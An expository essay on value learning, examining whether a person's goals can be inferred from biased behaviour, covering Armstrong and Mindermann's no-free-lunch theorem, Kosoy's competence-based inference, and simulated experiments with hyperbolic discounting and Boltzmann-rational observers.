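Suppose one answer is better than another by 1 unit, but raters give quality only half its full weight (β = 0.5), and the worse answer has a familiar format that adds 1 unit of default pull. Raters then choose the worse answer about 62% of the time, and the fitted reward ranks it higher by 0.5. The model assigns each answer whatever number fits best, so it needs no extra clause to represent the error. The right-hand side of the absorption condition is therefore zero, and any improvement in fit is enough to make the wrong goal score higher.

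### With a simplicity-weighted reference distribution

Kosoy and Appel's simplicity prior stops the copying function from scoring highest. It also helps a good deal against Ruth's rival goal, though less than one would like.

Let π be the policy Ruth actually follows. Under this prior no utility function can earn more than about K(π) bits, so the most that any rival can gain over the truth is

$$K(\pi)-g(U)$$

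up to a constant. This is the room for absorption. It is the part of the description of Ruth's behaviour that the true goal leaves unexplained. Against the coin-tosser the room was 94.9 bits, because the uniform distribution treats a policy that fits in one sentence as though it were as rare as any other list of 100 meals. Under a simplicity prior, a short bias leaves little room.

Next, compare the room with the cost. Suppose the policy of an unbiased person with Ruth's goal takes m bits to describe, and that adding the bias to her planner takes b bits more, so K(π) is about m + b. The same b bits, naming the cue and what she does when she meets it, can go into the utility function instead, so K(V) is about K(U) + b. If nothing shorter than m bits does as well as Ruth by the true goal, then g(U) is about m. And if nothing shorter than her own policy does as well by the rival, then g(V) is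 about m + b. The net scores are

$$g(U)-K(U)\approx m-K(U)\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(V)-K(V)\approx (m+b)-(K(U)+b)$$

and these are equal. The rival earns b bits for explaining the bias and pays b bits for describing it, while the true goal does neither. The tie at −9 in the three-policy canteen was one example.

The two "ifs" in that argument matter more than they may seem to. Suppose Ruth also plays chess and has some habit at the board. In this invented example, the goal "win" takes 500 bits, the shortest reasonably fast program that plays as she would without the habit takes 5,000, and the habit takes 30 whether it goes into the player or into the goal. We can treat optimality bits as equal to the length of the shortest program that does at least as well, which is roughly right if slightly longer programs together add little to the probability.

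| Kind of habit | Bits by "win" | Net | Bits by the rival | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, hardly affects her results | 5,000 | 4,500 | 5,030 | 4,500 |
| Common, loses her many games | 4,000 | 3,500 | 5,030 | 4,500 |
| Harmless, almost never comes up | 5,000 | 4,500 | 5,005 | 4,475 |

In the top row, the two goals tie. In the middle row, the habit loses Ruth so many games that a weaker player without it, whose program is only 4,000 bits long, wins as often as she does. Her score under "win" drops by 1,000 bits while her score under the rival goal stays the same, so the rival scores far higher. In the bottom row, the situation is so rare that a slightly stronger player without the habit does as well under the rival goal as Ruth does. The rival loses 30 bits for its clause and gains back only 5, so the true goal, "win", scores higher.

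So "near tie" applies to a bias that is common enough to be worth describing but does little damage. The more a common bias hurts a person by their own standards, the more the rule favours the view that they wanted the result. This is uncomfortable because people would most like help with the damaging biases.

A tie also lets the choice of programming language decide which goal scores higher. With a uniform distribution, the evidence eventually outgrew any constant difference between languages. When both goals come out at 4,500 bits, a change of language can easily add the few bits needed to separate them.

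Some errors are hard to move from the planner to the goal. Suppose Ruth loses at chess because she looks only three moves ahead. Writing that limit into a planner adds very little length. Writing it into a utility function would require specifying which positions mislead a player who looks three moves ahead, and the obvious way to do that is to include the player's whole method of search and judgement. This rival utility function would be nearly as long as her policy, and like the copying function it would have a net score of around zero. In general, errors that arise partway through a calculation seem harder to absorb into the goal than errors triggered by a visible cue.

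Hyperbolic discounting is harder to classify. Kosoy discusses it briefly in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, in response to the objection that people's preferences shift over time. Kosoy suggests that the framework may need an extension, or that a person's earlier and later selves may in effect cooperate and so behave as a single agent. In Ruth's case, her nine o'clock and noon selves would have to cooperate, and her tray gives no evidence that they do.

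### Armstrong's keyboard

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the planner-reward framework, reached a similar tie without using optimality bits. His example is the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number shifts people's judgements. In one experiment, researchers asked American students whether they would buy a product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked how much they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more.

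Armstrong imagines someone who values a cordless keyboard at $25, give or take random noise with a standard deviation of $5. If this person has just heard a number s, the answer becomes three quarters of $25 plus one quarter of s, with the same noise. When the numbers average 50, the average answer moves from $25 to $31.25. Three explanations can account for the noise:

- The keyboard is worth $25 to the person, and the answers vary at random.
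- The keyboard is worth $25 to the person, who has an anchoring bias, and the answers also vary at random.
- The person has no bias and really does want the keyboard more after hearing a high number, and the answers vary at random.

The top explanation is favored at first because it is the shortest, but it loses that advantage because random noise around $25 can't explain an average that settles at $31.25. Armstrong doesn't say how quickly this happens, but his figures imply a rate. If the numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 99, each answer counts against the noise-only explanation by about 2.6 bits on average, which would erase a 20-bit advantage in eight answers. Even if the noise is allowed to be wide enough to cover the scatter, the explanation loses about 1.1 bits per answer and is no longer favored after 19.

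The other two explanations are about equally long. One puts the formula with the quarter in it into the planner, and the other puts it into the reward function. They make identical predictions, so asking more students will never distinguish between them.

This sheds some light on why the canteen came out as it did. Scoring Ruth against coin tosses is much like allowing only the noise-only account of her mistakes. When that account fails, as it must with 40 cakes on exactly the 40 display days, the only place left for the pattern is her goal. Armstrong's version allows the planner to be biased as well, which brings the truth back to level. In neither case does the evidence favour the truth. (Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a stronger result, which covers any policy and much stranger rivals than these.)

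One could try to break the tie by penalising complexity more heavily in goals than in planners. Armstrong objects to treating the two differently because some of people's preferences really are complicated, for instance in music and cooking. A rule strict enough to keep the cake clause out of Ruth's inferred goal would also tend to remove detail about what she likes to eat.

In real judgments, an anchor's influence varies instead of having a fixed weight of one quarter. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* reports 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, who named the most they would pay for things like hotels and doughnuts or estimated the number of dots in a display. The anchor's effect grew with the size of the quantity. The paper's explanation is that larger quantities are harder to judge precisely, so a wider range of values seems plausible and the anchor has more influence. Armstrong's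 example adds noise after the bias, as if the two were independent, but these results suggest that they are related.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that knowing anchoring exists is not enough to specify the bias. A full account would have to say why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, why the percentages are what they are, and how susceptible each individual is. The true bias therefore takes a long description, but that length protects only the fine detail from being absorbed into the goal. A crude clause such as "worth more after hearing a high number" is short and captures most of the shift, so it would go into the goal early. Each refinement would follow once there were enough data to justify the added length.

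### Which biases are most exposed?

The worst case is a bias with a simple cue that turns up constantly. Impatience is a good candidate. Its cue, "it is available right now", takes few words to state and arises many times a day, and people give in to it much more than half the time. Giving in also damages their longer-term aims, which, based on the chess figures, widens the rival goal's lead. The daily smoker whom Evans and colleagues describe fits all of these conditions. Someone who leaves every default on a form unchanged is a less dramatic example.

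Recording the cue can lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. If an observer has the list of Ruth's lunches but doesn't know when cake was on display, and the display days follow no pattern, her cakes look just like her colleague's. Any rival goal then has to list them one by one, so "salad" still scores higher. An observer who also has the display schedule can cover the cakes with the 20-bit clause, and so infers the wrong goal. More detailed records of people's circumstances make their behaviour easier to predict, but they can also let an observer describe a bias briefly enough to mistake it for a goal.

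In pairwise comparisons, a reward can perfectly fit a bias toward one option, like the pull of the familiar format, but it may not be able to fit a distortion specific to one pair. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices. Xing proves that an exact Bradley–Terry reward exists only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, and that attention which varies from pair to pair usually breaks this condition. Human votes on pairs of chatbots in the Chatbot Arena dataset break it by more than sampling noise can explain. The misfit is a useful warning, but the fitted reward can still rank options wrongly. In one of Xing's examples, people attend ten times as closely to the choice between B and C as to the choice between A and C. The majority picks the better option in every pair, yet the fitted reward ranks B above A even though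 A is better.

The safest mistakes are those a person makes only once or twice and in no recognisable circumstances, such as misreading a contract or adding up a bill wrongly. Each occurrence improves the rival goal's score by a few bits, but the bits needed to describe it cancel that gain. Biases that depend on a long and irregular combination of conditions are also fairly safe while the record is short. If Ruth took cake only on display days in months when her sister was visiting, unless it was lemon, the clause describing this might take 80 bits. Someone scoring her against coin tosses would then need to see 27 such cakes in 100 lunches before concluding that this was what she wanted.

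## Can behaviour and simplicity alone separate rationality from goals?

"Salad unless cake is on display" is at least a goal some people might have. If we assume nothing about how Ruth makes decisions, her lunches fit equally well with wanting nothing, or with hating salad and being very bad at avoiding it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is compatible with any goal, and argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Kosoy disagrees and thinks an observer can infer a utility function from behaviour.

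### Any goal fits any behaviour

To make the observer's job as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up, and exactly how the environment responds to each action. Watching Ruth for longer would therefore teach this observer nothing, so the difficulty does not come from small samples.

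Formally, the environment has a set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, and a probability of moving from each state to each other state after each action. A reward function R gives every combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A policy π picks one action in each state. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy if p(R) = π. The canteen has two states (cake on display, or not) and two actions, and Ruth takes cake in one state and salad in the other.

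Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π (Theorem 1). For the proof, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

The problem doesn't depend on the planner in the proof, which ignores goals altogether. We can see this by counting the planners in the canteen. If we ignore ties, a goal there is defined by which dish is better in each of the two states, so there are four possible goals. There are also four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each goal, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. For any given goal, 64 of these planners produce Ruth's policy. If we initially treat all 256 planners as equally likely, whatever the goal, observing her behaviour doesn't change the probability of any goal.

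The same point holds for anyone who wants to apply Bayes's theorem. The probability of seeing Ruth's policy if she has the goal R is

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

and this has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Her policy doesn't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

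The second half of Theorem 1 is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out only planners that could never have produced it, such as one that takes salad every day regardless of the goal.

### How badly a helper could do

An assistant might give up on identifying the goal and look for a way of helping that is never very bad. There is a limit on this too. The regret of a policy is the difference between the best total reward anyone could expect and the total that the policy achieves:

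$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)=V^*_R(s)-V^{\pi}_R(s)$$

Here s is the state in which the policy starts. In 2017, Tom Everitt and colleagues showed that for any policy π,

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)(s)$$

In this formula, π is what the assistant does. For any π, the person might have a goal for which the assistant's regret is at least half the largest possible.

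To prove the bound, let R be the reward function with the largest gap between the best and worst policies' scores. If the assistant's policy scores in the lower half of that gap, its regret under R is at least half the gap. If it scores in the upper half, its regret under −R is at least half the gap, because −R reverses the scale. So the assistant can't do well under both R and −R, and without assumptions about the planner it can't rule out either.

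Suppose at a single lunch the dish Ruth wants is worth 1 and the other is worth −1. The largest possible regret is 2. An assistant that picks by coin toss has an expected regret of 1 whichever dish she wants, and by the bound no assistant can guarantee a lower one.

Results like these are called no-free-lunch theorems, because they show that no method can do well in every case without assumptions. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's conference submission objected that this part was not new. Everitt and colleagues had proved their theorem for an agent that sees a corrupted version of its reward. An unknown planner between goal and behaviour plays the same role as an unknown corruption between the true reward and the reward the agent sees. The reviewer thought the argument about simplicity was the real contribution, and that seems right, since few people would expect to learn Ruth's goal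 without assumptions, but many would expect simplicity to be enough.

### Two more familiar ambiguities

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have long known that even a perfectly rational person's behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh divide the reasons into two kinds. One kind, which they call representational, is harmless because multiplying every reward by 10, or adding 3 to all of them, doesn't change how the person ranks possible behaviours.

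The other kind is experimental and arises when the person has faced too few different choices. For example, we don't know how Ruth ranks display days against ordinary days. If a person always acts optimally, observing her in a wide enough range of environments resolves this kind.

Observing Ruth in new environments does not remove the ambiguity in Theorem 1. Suppose the canteen opens a second counter with no cake on it, and Ruth keeps going to the one with the cake display. She may want to be near the cake, or the bias that makes her take cake may also affect which counter she walks to. Each new environment adds to her known policy, but the theorem still applies to the larger policy.

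### Degenerate and reversed explanations

The usual response to a no-free-lunch theorem is to prefer simple hypotheses. Here that means measuring the description length of the whole pair, K(p, R), and giving shorter pairs a higher prior probability. One might hope that this would eliminate the silly explanations of Ruth's lunches. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three of them stay among the shortest compatible pairs, and that a fourth is about as short as the true pair:

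- **Ruth wants nothing.** The reward is 0 for every action, and the planner returns her policy regardless. They write this pair as $(p_\pi, 0)$.
- **Ruth wants to behave exactly as she does.** The reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 for whatever her policy would do and 0 for anything else. A "greedy" planner, $p_g$, picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This is the copying function again.
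- **Ruth wants to avoid behaving as she does, and always fails.** The reward function is $-R_\pi$, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
- **Ruth wants the reverse of her real goal, and pursues the reverse of what she wants.** If (p, R) is the true pair, this one is (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so her behaviour is the same.

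They call the top three degenerate. An assistant that accepted one of these explanations could do a lot of harm. If it thought Ruth wanted nothing, it would have no reason to favour any action over another. If it thought she wanted to behave exactly as she does, it would get in her way when she tried to change. If it accepted the reversed pair, it would try to keep her away from salad.

The degenerate pairs are short because any compatible pair contains everything needed to build them. Applying the planner to the goal in any compatible pair gives Ruth's policy, and the instruction to do that is very short. So the shortest description of her policy can't be much longer than the shortest compatible pair. Each degenerate pair adds only a short instruction to that description, such as "ignore the reward and do this" or "give 1 if the action matches this, otherwise 0". No compatible pair, including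 the one Ruth really has, can therefore be much shorter than the degenerate ones.

What counts as "much" depends on the programming language, because description lengths do. To exclude languages designed to favour one pair, Armstrong and Mindermann consider four conversions, which turn any compatible pair into one of the three degenerate pairs or into its own reverse. A language is "c-reasonable" if none of these conversions lengthens a description by more than c bits. In an ordinary programming language, c should be small. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop, a comparison and somewhere to store the best action so far.

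It follows almost immediately that, in a c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the shortest compatible pair, and the reversed pair is within c bits of the original.

These propositions are proved, but the one about degenerate pairs is weaker than it may sound. If c is 30, a degenerate pair could be a billion times less probable than the sensible pair under a simplicity prior and still count as "among the simplest". The reviewer of the Armstrong and Mindermann draft complained about a similar constant and asked for an upper bound. The published paper gives no number and requires only that c seem intuitively low enough.

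The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. Changing "pick the best" to "pick the worst" adds no length in a language that has a word for each, and if the reversed pair is a few bits longer in one language, it will be a few bits shorter in another. So simplicity barely helps us tell whether Ruth wants salad or wants to avoid it, which is the most basic question about her.

### Is the sensible explanation more complicated?

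The case against simplicity depends heavily on a further claim, that the sensible pair is substantially longer than the shortest one. If the sensible pair were itself the shortest by 30 bits, leaving aside its reverse, a simplicity prior would strongly favour it over the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is longer but do not prove it. They call a pair "reasonable" if it fits human judgements about rationality. Nobody has formally defined this, and a good definition would probably solve the whole problem.

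The submitted draft contained a formal proof, but the proof assumed that Ruth's biases would take many extra bits to describe even for someone who already had her policy. The reviewer called this a strong assumption without a justification, but was later convinced by the explanation in the reply to the reviews. The published paper gives mostly qualitative arguments for the conjecture.

One of these arguments is that a sensible pair contains a lot of information about Ruth's mistakes. From her planner and her goal, one can calculate how much she loses by her own standards in every situation. The degenerate pairs give trivial answers, because she never loses anything if she wants nothing or wants to do exactly what she does, and she loses the same amount at every step if she wants the opposite. The sensible pair therefore has to specify both her policy and a complicated pattern of errors, which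 should take longer than specifying her policy alone.

But this doesn't follow. Suppose the shortest program that prints a planet's positions over the last thousand years uses the law of gravity and a starting point. The program also determines where the planet would have gone from a different starting point, which the list of positions does not. That extra information doesn't make the program longer, because using the law was already the shortest way to print the list. In the same way, if the shortest program for Ruth's behaviour works by applying a planner to a goal, her map of errors adds no length. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program, and would be slightly longer than the sensible pair.

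Critics also object, by analogy with physics, that the argument proves too much. Physicists also explain events with a pair, laws and initial conditions, and that pair has degenerate versions. A single law could list everything that will ever happen, with no initial conditions, or the initial conditions could contain the full history, with laws that do nothing. Both versions are nearly as short as the shortest explanation, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of physics.

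I think the comparison shows that the short degenerate pairs are not enough to make the case. Physics does have an advantage, because a physicist can start a ball from somewhere else and see whether the same law still predicts its path. It is much harder to give Ruth's planner a different goal and see what it does. An experimenter could come closest by paying her to pursue a known goal, but would have to assume that she decides about lunch in the same way.

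Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that people disagree about which choices are rational, so specifying whose judgement the pair reflects takes extra bits. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour without finding one, though they describe this as indicative, not as proof. It is fairly weak evidence, because description length measures how long a program is, not how hard it is to find.

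The conjecture may still be true, for a plainer reason. The shortest description of a human being probably doesn't contain one part labelled "goal" and another labelled "planner". The shortest program that reproduces Ruth's behaviour might describe how her brain develops and learns without separating the two, so someone would have to add that division. If 1,000 ways of dividing the program were about equally short, picking out the sensible one would take about 10 extra bits, and we would have no particular reason to expect it to be the shortest.

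### Counting running time does not help

Description length doesn't measure how long a program runs, so some have hoped that a measure that includes time would exclude the copying function, because the greedy planner looks slow. To find the action with the highest reward, the planner must check every action, and each check means running Ruth's whole policy. With 50 dishes on the menu, it runs her policy 50 times to choose one lunch.

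Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, one that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length and one that adds the running time itself. Neither affects the pair in which Ruth wants nothing, because its planner doesn't use the reward and runs her policy only once.

The proof handles the copying function by letting the planner read the program that computes the reward, instead of only the numbers it returns. If the program has the form "run this policy and give 1 for a match", the planner runs the policy once and takes the action it returns. On every other reward function it behaves like the ordinary greedy planner. The proof is only a sketch, and for the copying function and its negative it needs the extra assumption that planners can read programs. But one degenerate pair is enough to cause the problem. The proof also has no bearing on the conjecture about the sensible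 pair, because it doesn't show how that pair compares once we count time.

Other repairs are easier to rule out. If we penalise only complicated goals, the best explanation is that Ruth wants nothing, because no goal is simpler. If we penalise only complicated planners, the greedy planner scores very well, and we get the copying function as Ruth's goal. Requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. In one such mixture, Ruth wants nothing from Monday to Wednesday, and on Thursday and Friday she wants to do exactly what she does.

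Excluding the three pairs by name would take only a couple of bits, but other pairs, almost as empty, would take their place. Someone who kept adding rules until only the sensible pair was left would have supplied most of the answer themselves.

### Kosoy's reply

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that behaviour alone can support attributing a utility function to someone, contrary to the view it ascribes to Armstrong and Mindermann. Kosoy doesn't dispute their proofs, but she replaces the length of the planner-goal pair with a competence score that doesn't require describing the planner. The score measures how hard it would be to serve a goal as well as the person does, and subtracts only the length of the goal.

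Kosoy applies this test to the copying function. The test is also easy to apply to the other pairs, using the figures from the earlier chess example: 500 bits for the goal "win", 5,000 for a player without Ruth's habit, and 30 for the habit. The table uses the version where the habit comes up often but hardly affects her results.

| What Ruth supposedly wants | How she supposedly decides | Length of the goal | Bits earned | Net score |
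|---|---|---|---|---|
| To win | Plays well, apart from one habit | 500 | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Nothing | Follows her policy regardless | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| To play exactly as she does | Does what she wants | 5,030 | 5,030 | About 0 |
| Not to play as she does | Does the opposite of what she wants | 5,030 | About 0 | −5,030 |
| To lose | Plays for the opposite of what she wants | 500 | About 0 | −500 |
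| To win, but with the habit | Plays well | 530 | 5,030 | 4,500 |

The three degenerate pairs all fail. If Ruth wants nothing, every program does as well as she does, so she gets no credit. With a simplicity-weighted reference distribution, the copying function gives her many bits of credit but takes as many bits to describe. The negative of that function takes just as many bits to describe and gives her no credit.

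The score also rules out "to lose", which simplicity could not do. A program that resigns on its first move is very short and loses at least as often as Ruth does. In general, being good at a goal makes its reverse implausible. If only one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as Ruth by her real goal, then at least 1,023 in 1,024 do at least as well by its reverse, so her score for the reverse is no more than 0.0014 bits.

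The last row of the table is the bias-as-goal rival, which scores the same as the true explanation. If the habit makes Ruth lose many games, the rival scores better by 1,000 bits, as before.

The number of near-ties also doubles with each ambiguous habit. Suppose Ruth has ten habits that come up often and do little damage. Each could belong to her planner or to her goal, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate goals with roughly equal scores. If they tie exactly, her real goal gets less than a thousandth of the probability. Each candidate treats some of her habits as errors and the rest as things she wants, and each looks reasonable rather than degenerate.

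### Competence is an assumption too

Kosoy's reply is compatible with Theorem 1. Someone who wants to lose at chess and reliably fails would play the same games as Ruth, so no move she makes could count against that explanation. The score rules it out because the method assumes in advance that people tend to do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which goals are likely, or what counts as roughly rational, that doesn't come from observing behaviour. They say their result is no reason for despair, and hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient.

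A good candidate for a minimal assumption seems to be that people are better than chance at getting what they want. Almost everybody already believes this of almost everybody else, and it lets us tell whether Ruth wants salad or wants to avoid it. But it also requires further choices, such as which policies to compare her with, and those are harder to defend as common sense.

Kosoy is open about needing some such premise. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that words like "good" and "safe" make sense only within a model where people have more or less well-defined values and choose according to them. The model needn't be perfectly accurate. Astronomers can usefully talk about the sun's centre of mass even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This is a reasonable defence of the idea that Ruth has a goal and pursues it, but it doesn't help to decide whether taking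 the cake is part of pursuing it.

Kosoy also doubts that irrational behaviour reveals anything fundamental about human preferences. She suggests that it comes from limited computation or information, from errors that vanish in the relevant limit, or from noise. Looking only three moves ahead at chess is a limit on computation, and picking up the wrong plate is noise. Ruth's weakness for displayed cake is harder to classify. She may be less able to compute what is good for her when she can see cake, but an observer who called this a computational limit would already have decided that it wasn't a preference.

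Kosoy speculates that a more developed version of her proposal would treat some of a person's inner mental life as inputs and outputs, so that "policy" would cover more than visible behaviour. This would give an observer more evidence, but Theorem 1 would also apply to the larger policy.

### The uniqueness conjecture

Showing that the copying function scores badly does not yet show that the right goal scores best. Kosoy wants a theorem that a sufficiently capable agent's behaviour almost completely determines its utility function. She has called the inference formula a best guess, and said she would be much more confident in it if somebody proved results like this one. She also wants a proof that a helper with better access to information can infer the agent's goal and pursue it more successfully than the agent could alone.

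*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes the first of these precise for an extreme case, in which the agent's beliefs are known, its score is infinite, and its policy is optimal (the AIXI policy) for some computable utility function. Kosoy assumes separately that such a function exists, because an infinite score doesn't guarantee it.

Call two utility functions u and v locally equivalent if, around every possible history x, there is a neighbourhood in which

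$$u(y)=\alpha\,v(y)+\beta,\qquad \alpha>0$$

Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is the AIXI policy for two computable utility functions, those functions are locally equivalent. This means that within each neighbourhood they differ only in scale and zero point, though the size of these differences can change from one neighbourhood to another. A neighbourhood contains all the histories (infinite sequences of actions and observations) that begin in the same way for some number of steps. Kosoy required only local equivalence because a small change to a reward that comes up a limited number of times might never alter the best policy.

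A reader asked whether the conjecture allowed for other changes that preserve the ranking of outcomes, such as squaring every utility. Kosoy replied that squaring changes expected values, so it can change what an agent should do. Suppose an agent chooses between a certain utility of 0.6 and a coin toss between utilities of 1 and 0. The certain option has the higher expected utility before squaring (0.6 against 0.5) but the lower one after (0.36 against 0.5). An agent's choices across enough gambles therefore reveal more than how it ranks outcomes.

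The same reader then asked about changes far from anything the agent does, which led Kosoy to withdraw the conjecture as stated. The counterexample, described earlier, sets utility to 0 after an action that the best policy never takes. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, this can only make the action less attractive. The original and altered utilities disagree about what would follow that action, which matters because a helper may be able to bring about outcomes that the person never could.

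Kosoy listed four possible repairs:

- Let utility depend only on what the agent observes, and not on its actions.
- Use "instrumental" reward functions, which depend on how the environment would respond to the agent from that point on.
- Claim only that the two functions agree about histories that the policy actually produces. Kosoy notes that this may be too little for a helper that has to outperform the person.
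- Require the policy to be the best one even after actions it would never take. It isn't clear how to extend this to agents with a finite score.

The repair that drops actions met a counterexample of its own. Imagine an agent with two possible actions and two possible observations, "green" and "red". Let k be the number of greens before the first red, and compare the utility functions

$$U_1=1-2^{-k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad U_2=1-3^{-k}$$

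Both functions depend only on observations and reward a long opening run of greens. If one action is always the most likely to produce another green, always taking it is the best policy for both. Yet the functions are not locally equivalent. $1 - U_1$ is $(3/2)^k$ times $1 - U_2$, and this ratio grows with the length of the run, so no single α works near the all-green history.

Always taking the same action is a very simple policy, so its agency score is small. The example therefore doesn't refute a version of the conjecture restricted to agents with an infinite score. The reader who found the example suspects that this version also fails, but says a concrete counterexample would be hard to construct. In a later review of the agenda, Kosoy lists several new results and directions, but none concerns this conjecture.

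Kosoy's argument also depends heavily on the simplifying assumption that the agent's beliefs are known. An agent's choices depend on probabilities multiplied by utilities. If we make rain half as likely and getting wet twice as bad, every decision about carrying an umbrella stays the same. Kosoy therefore says in a footnote that someone trying to infer beliefs and goals together should aim to recover only the product of probability and utility. This ambiguity affects perfectly rational agents as well as biased ones.

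There is also no neutral choice of beliefs to assume. AIXI's beliefs come from a simplicity prior, which depends on a programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no known theorem limits how much the choice of language affects AIXI's behaviour, and they describe languages that make it misbehave drastically. The best policy for a given goal can therefore depend on the language. Kosoy's inference is more stable in one respect, because once the beliefs are fixed, changing the language used to measure description lengths shifts the scores by at most a constant.

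Even a successful repair might not help with biases. Kosoy presumes that inference becomes exact only as the agent approaches optimality, where a helper has no mistakes left to correct. For someone with a systematic bias, a uniqueness theorem about best policies could even support the wrong answer. Suppose Ruth pursues "salad" flawlessly except that she always takes displayed cake. Her policy is then the best one for "salad unless cake is on display", not for "salad". If the theorem applied to her at all, it would show that the goal with the cake exception, or one locally equivalent to it, was the only goal she served perfectly.

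## How far wrong does inference go when the model of human error is wrong?

Ruth and her canteen are an invented example. Researchers mostly use simulated people, whose goals they set themselves, to measure how far a wrong model of human error can mislead an observer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that nobody knows real people's true goals, and that an experimenter who asks people what they want has to assume something about which biases affect their answers.

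Most of these studies test an observer who allows only for noise. In the standard version, called Boltzmann rationality, better actions are more likely:

$$P(a)\;\propto\;e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, and β measures how reliably she chooses the best action. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is very high she almost always picks the best one.

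### Doughnuts and deadlines

The diner who may have been avoiding a doughnut shop comes from an experiment by Evans and colleagues, in which simulated diners walk around a map of restaurants. Each restaurant gives part of its utility on arrival and the rest one step later. The diners discount hyperbolically, dividing any utility that is d steps away by 1 + kd, so a nearby doughnut shop can tempt them away from a vegetarian café they like better overall. A "naive" diner doesn't foresee this, so she takes the shortest route to the café and gives in when she reaches the doughnut shop on the way. A "sophisticated" diner knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

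In the main test, the observer saw one diner make three trips. Two ended at the doughnut shop and one at the café, by the long route. A model without inconsistent discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. A model that allowed for this bias gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% said she preferred the café.

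The bias here is systematic, and leaving it out of the model reversed the answer. But support for the corrected answer is weak. Twenty-seven people out of 50 is close to an even split, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in three. The human judgments also don't establish the correct answer, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard.

Two further experiments suggest that people rely heavily on background knowledge. A group of 120 people who had already seen the diner choose the café twice, and knew she was well informed, rated temptation as the best explanation of her next trip. Groups of 31 and 40 people who had no such background and wrote their own explanations mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation.

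In a 2017 blog post, Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar failure with procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit, and finishing earns a reward that shrinks slightly each day she delays. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day.

After Alice has waited six days, the noise-only model assigns a very high probability to the reward being worth less to her than the work, which would mean she doesn't care about the paper. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns this a high probability. When Alice finally does the work, the noise-only model's estimate of the reward returns almost to what it was before any observations, because the model now treats her behavior on all nine days as random.

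Alice's delays all bias the inference in the same direction, as Ruth's cakes do. But the deadline eventually leads Alice to act in a way that doesn't fit the false goal. If the record had stopped on the eighth day, nothing in it would have corrected the mistake.

Forgetting can also bias behavior in the same direction each time. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that if someone repeatedly forgets her passwords, an observer might infer that she intends to keep resetting them.

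An observer can make a similar error about a person who makes no mistakes. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring work will predict her correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes her plan should do better, but if it gets the details slightly wrong, it can easily miss more than one day in 100. An observer who scores models only on their predictions may therefore choose the one with the false goal.

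### Biases can reveal what people want

A bias does less damage if the observer understands it, and it can even help. Suppose two people prefer salad to cake, one by 1 unit and the other by 5. If both always choose perfectly, both take the salad, and the observer can't tell how strongly each prefers it. Now suppose that seeing the cake biases both of them toward it by 3 units. The first takes the cake and the second still takes the salad, so an observer who knows the size of the bias can infer that the first prefers salad by less than 3 units and the second by more.

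Chan and colleagues tested this idea by modifying the Bellman equation, which rational planners use to value a situation by adding the reward available now to the discounted value of what comes next. They changed one part of the equation at a time to produce biases such as optimism, loss aversion and several kinds of short-sightedness. In 20 small random environments, an observer who knew exactly which bias a simulated person had, and how strong it was, had to infer which of 64 reward functions the person had. For every bias except loss aversion, there was some strength at which 30 steps of biased behaviour identified the reward better than 30 steps of perfect behaviour. Many other strengths made the inference worse.

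The same result held in a driving simulator, where the driver had one of four reward functions, so the observer had 2 bits to learn. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward function they had, so the observer learned about 0.01 bits from them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so the observer learned 1 bit from them.

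Noise can be informative too. Someone who always picks the dish she prefers out of two reveals only which one she likes better. If she sometimes slips, and does so more often when the difference is small, the frequency of her slips also shows how much better she likes it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a noisy person reveals her reward function completely while a rational one reveals nothing.

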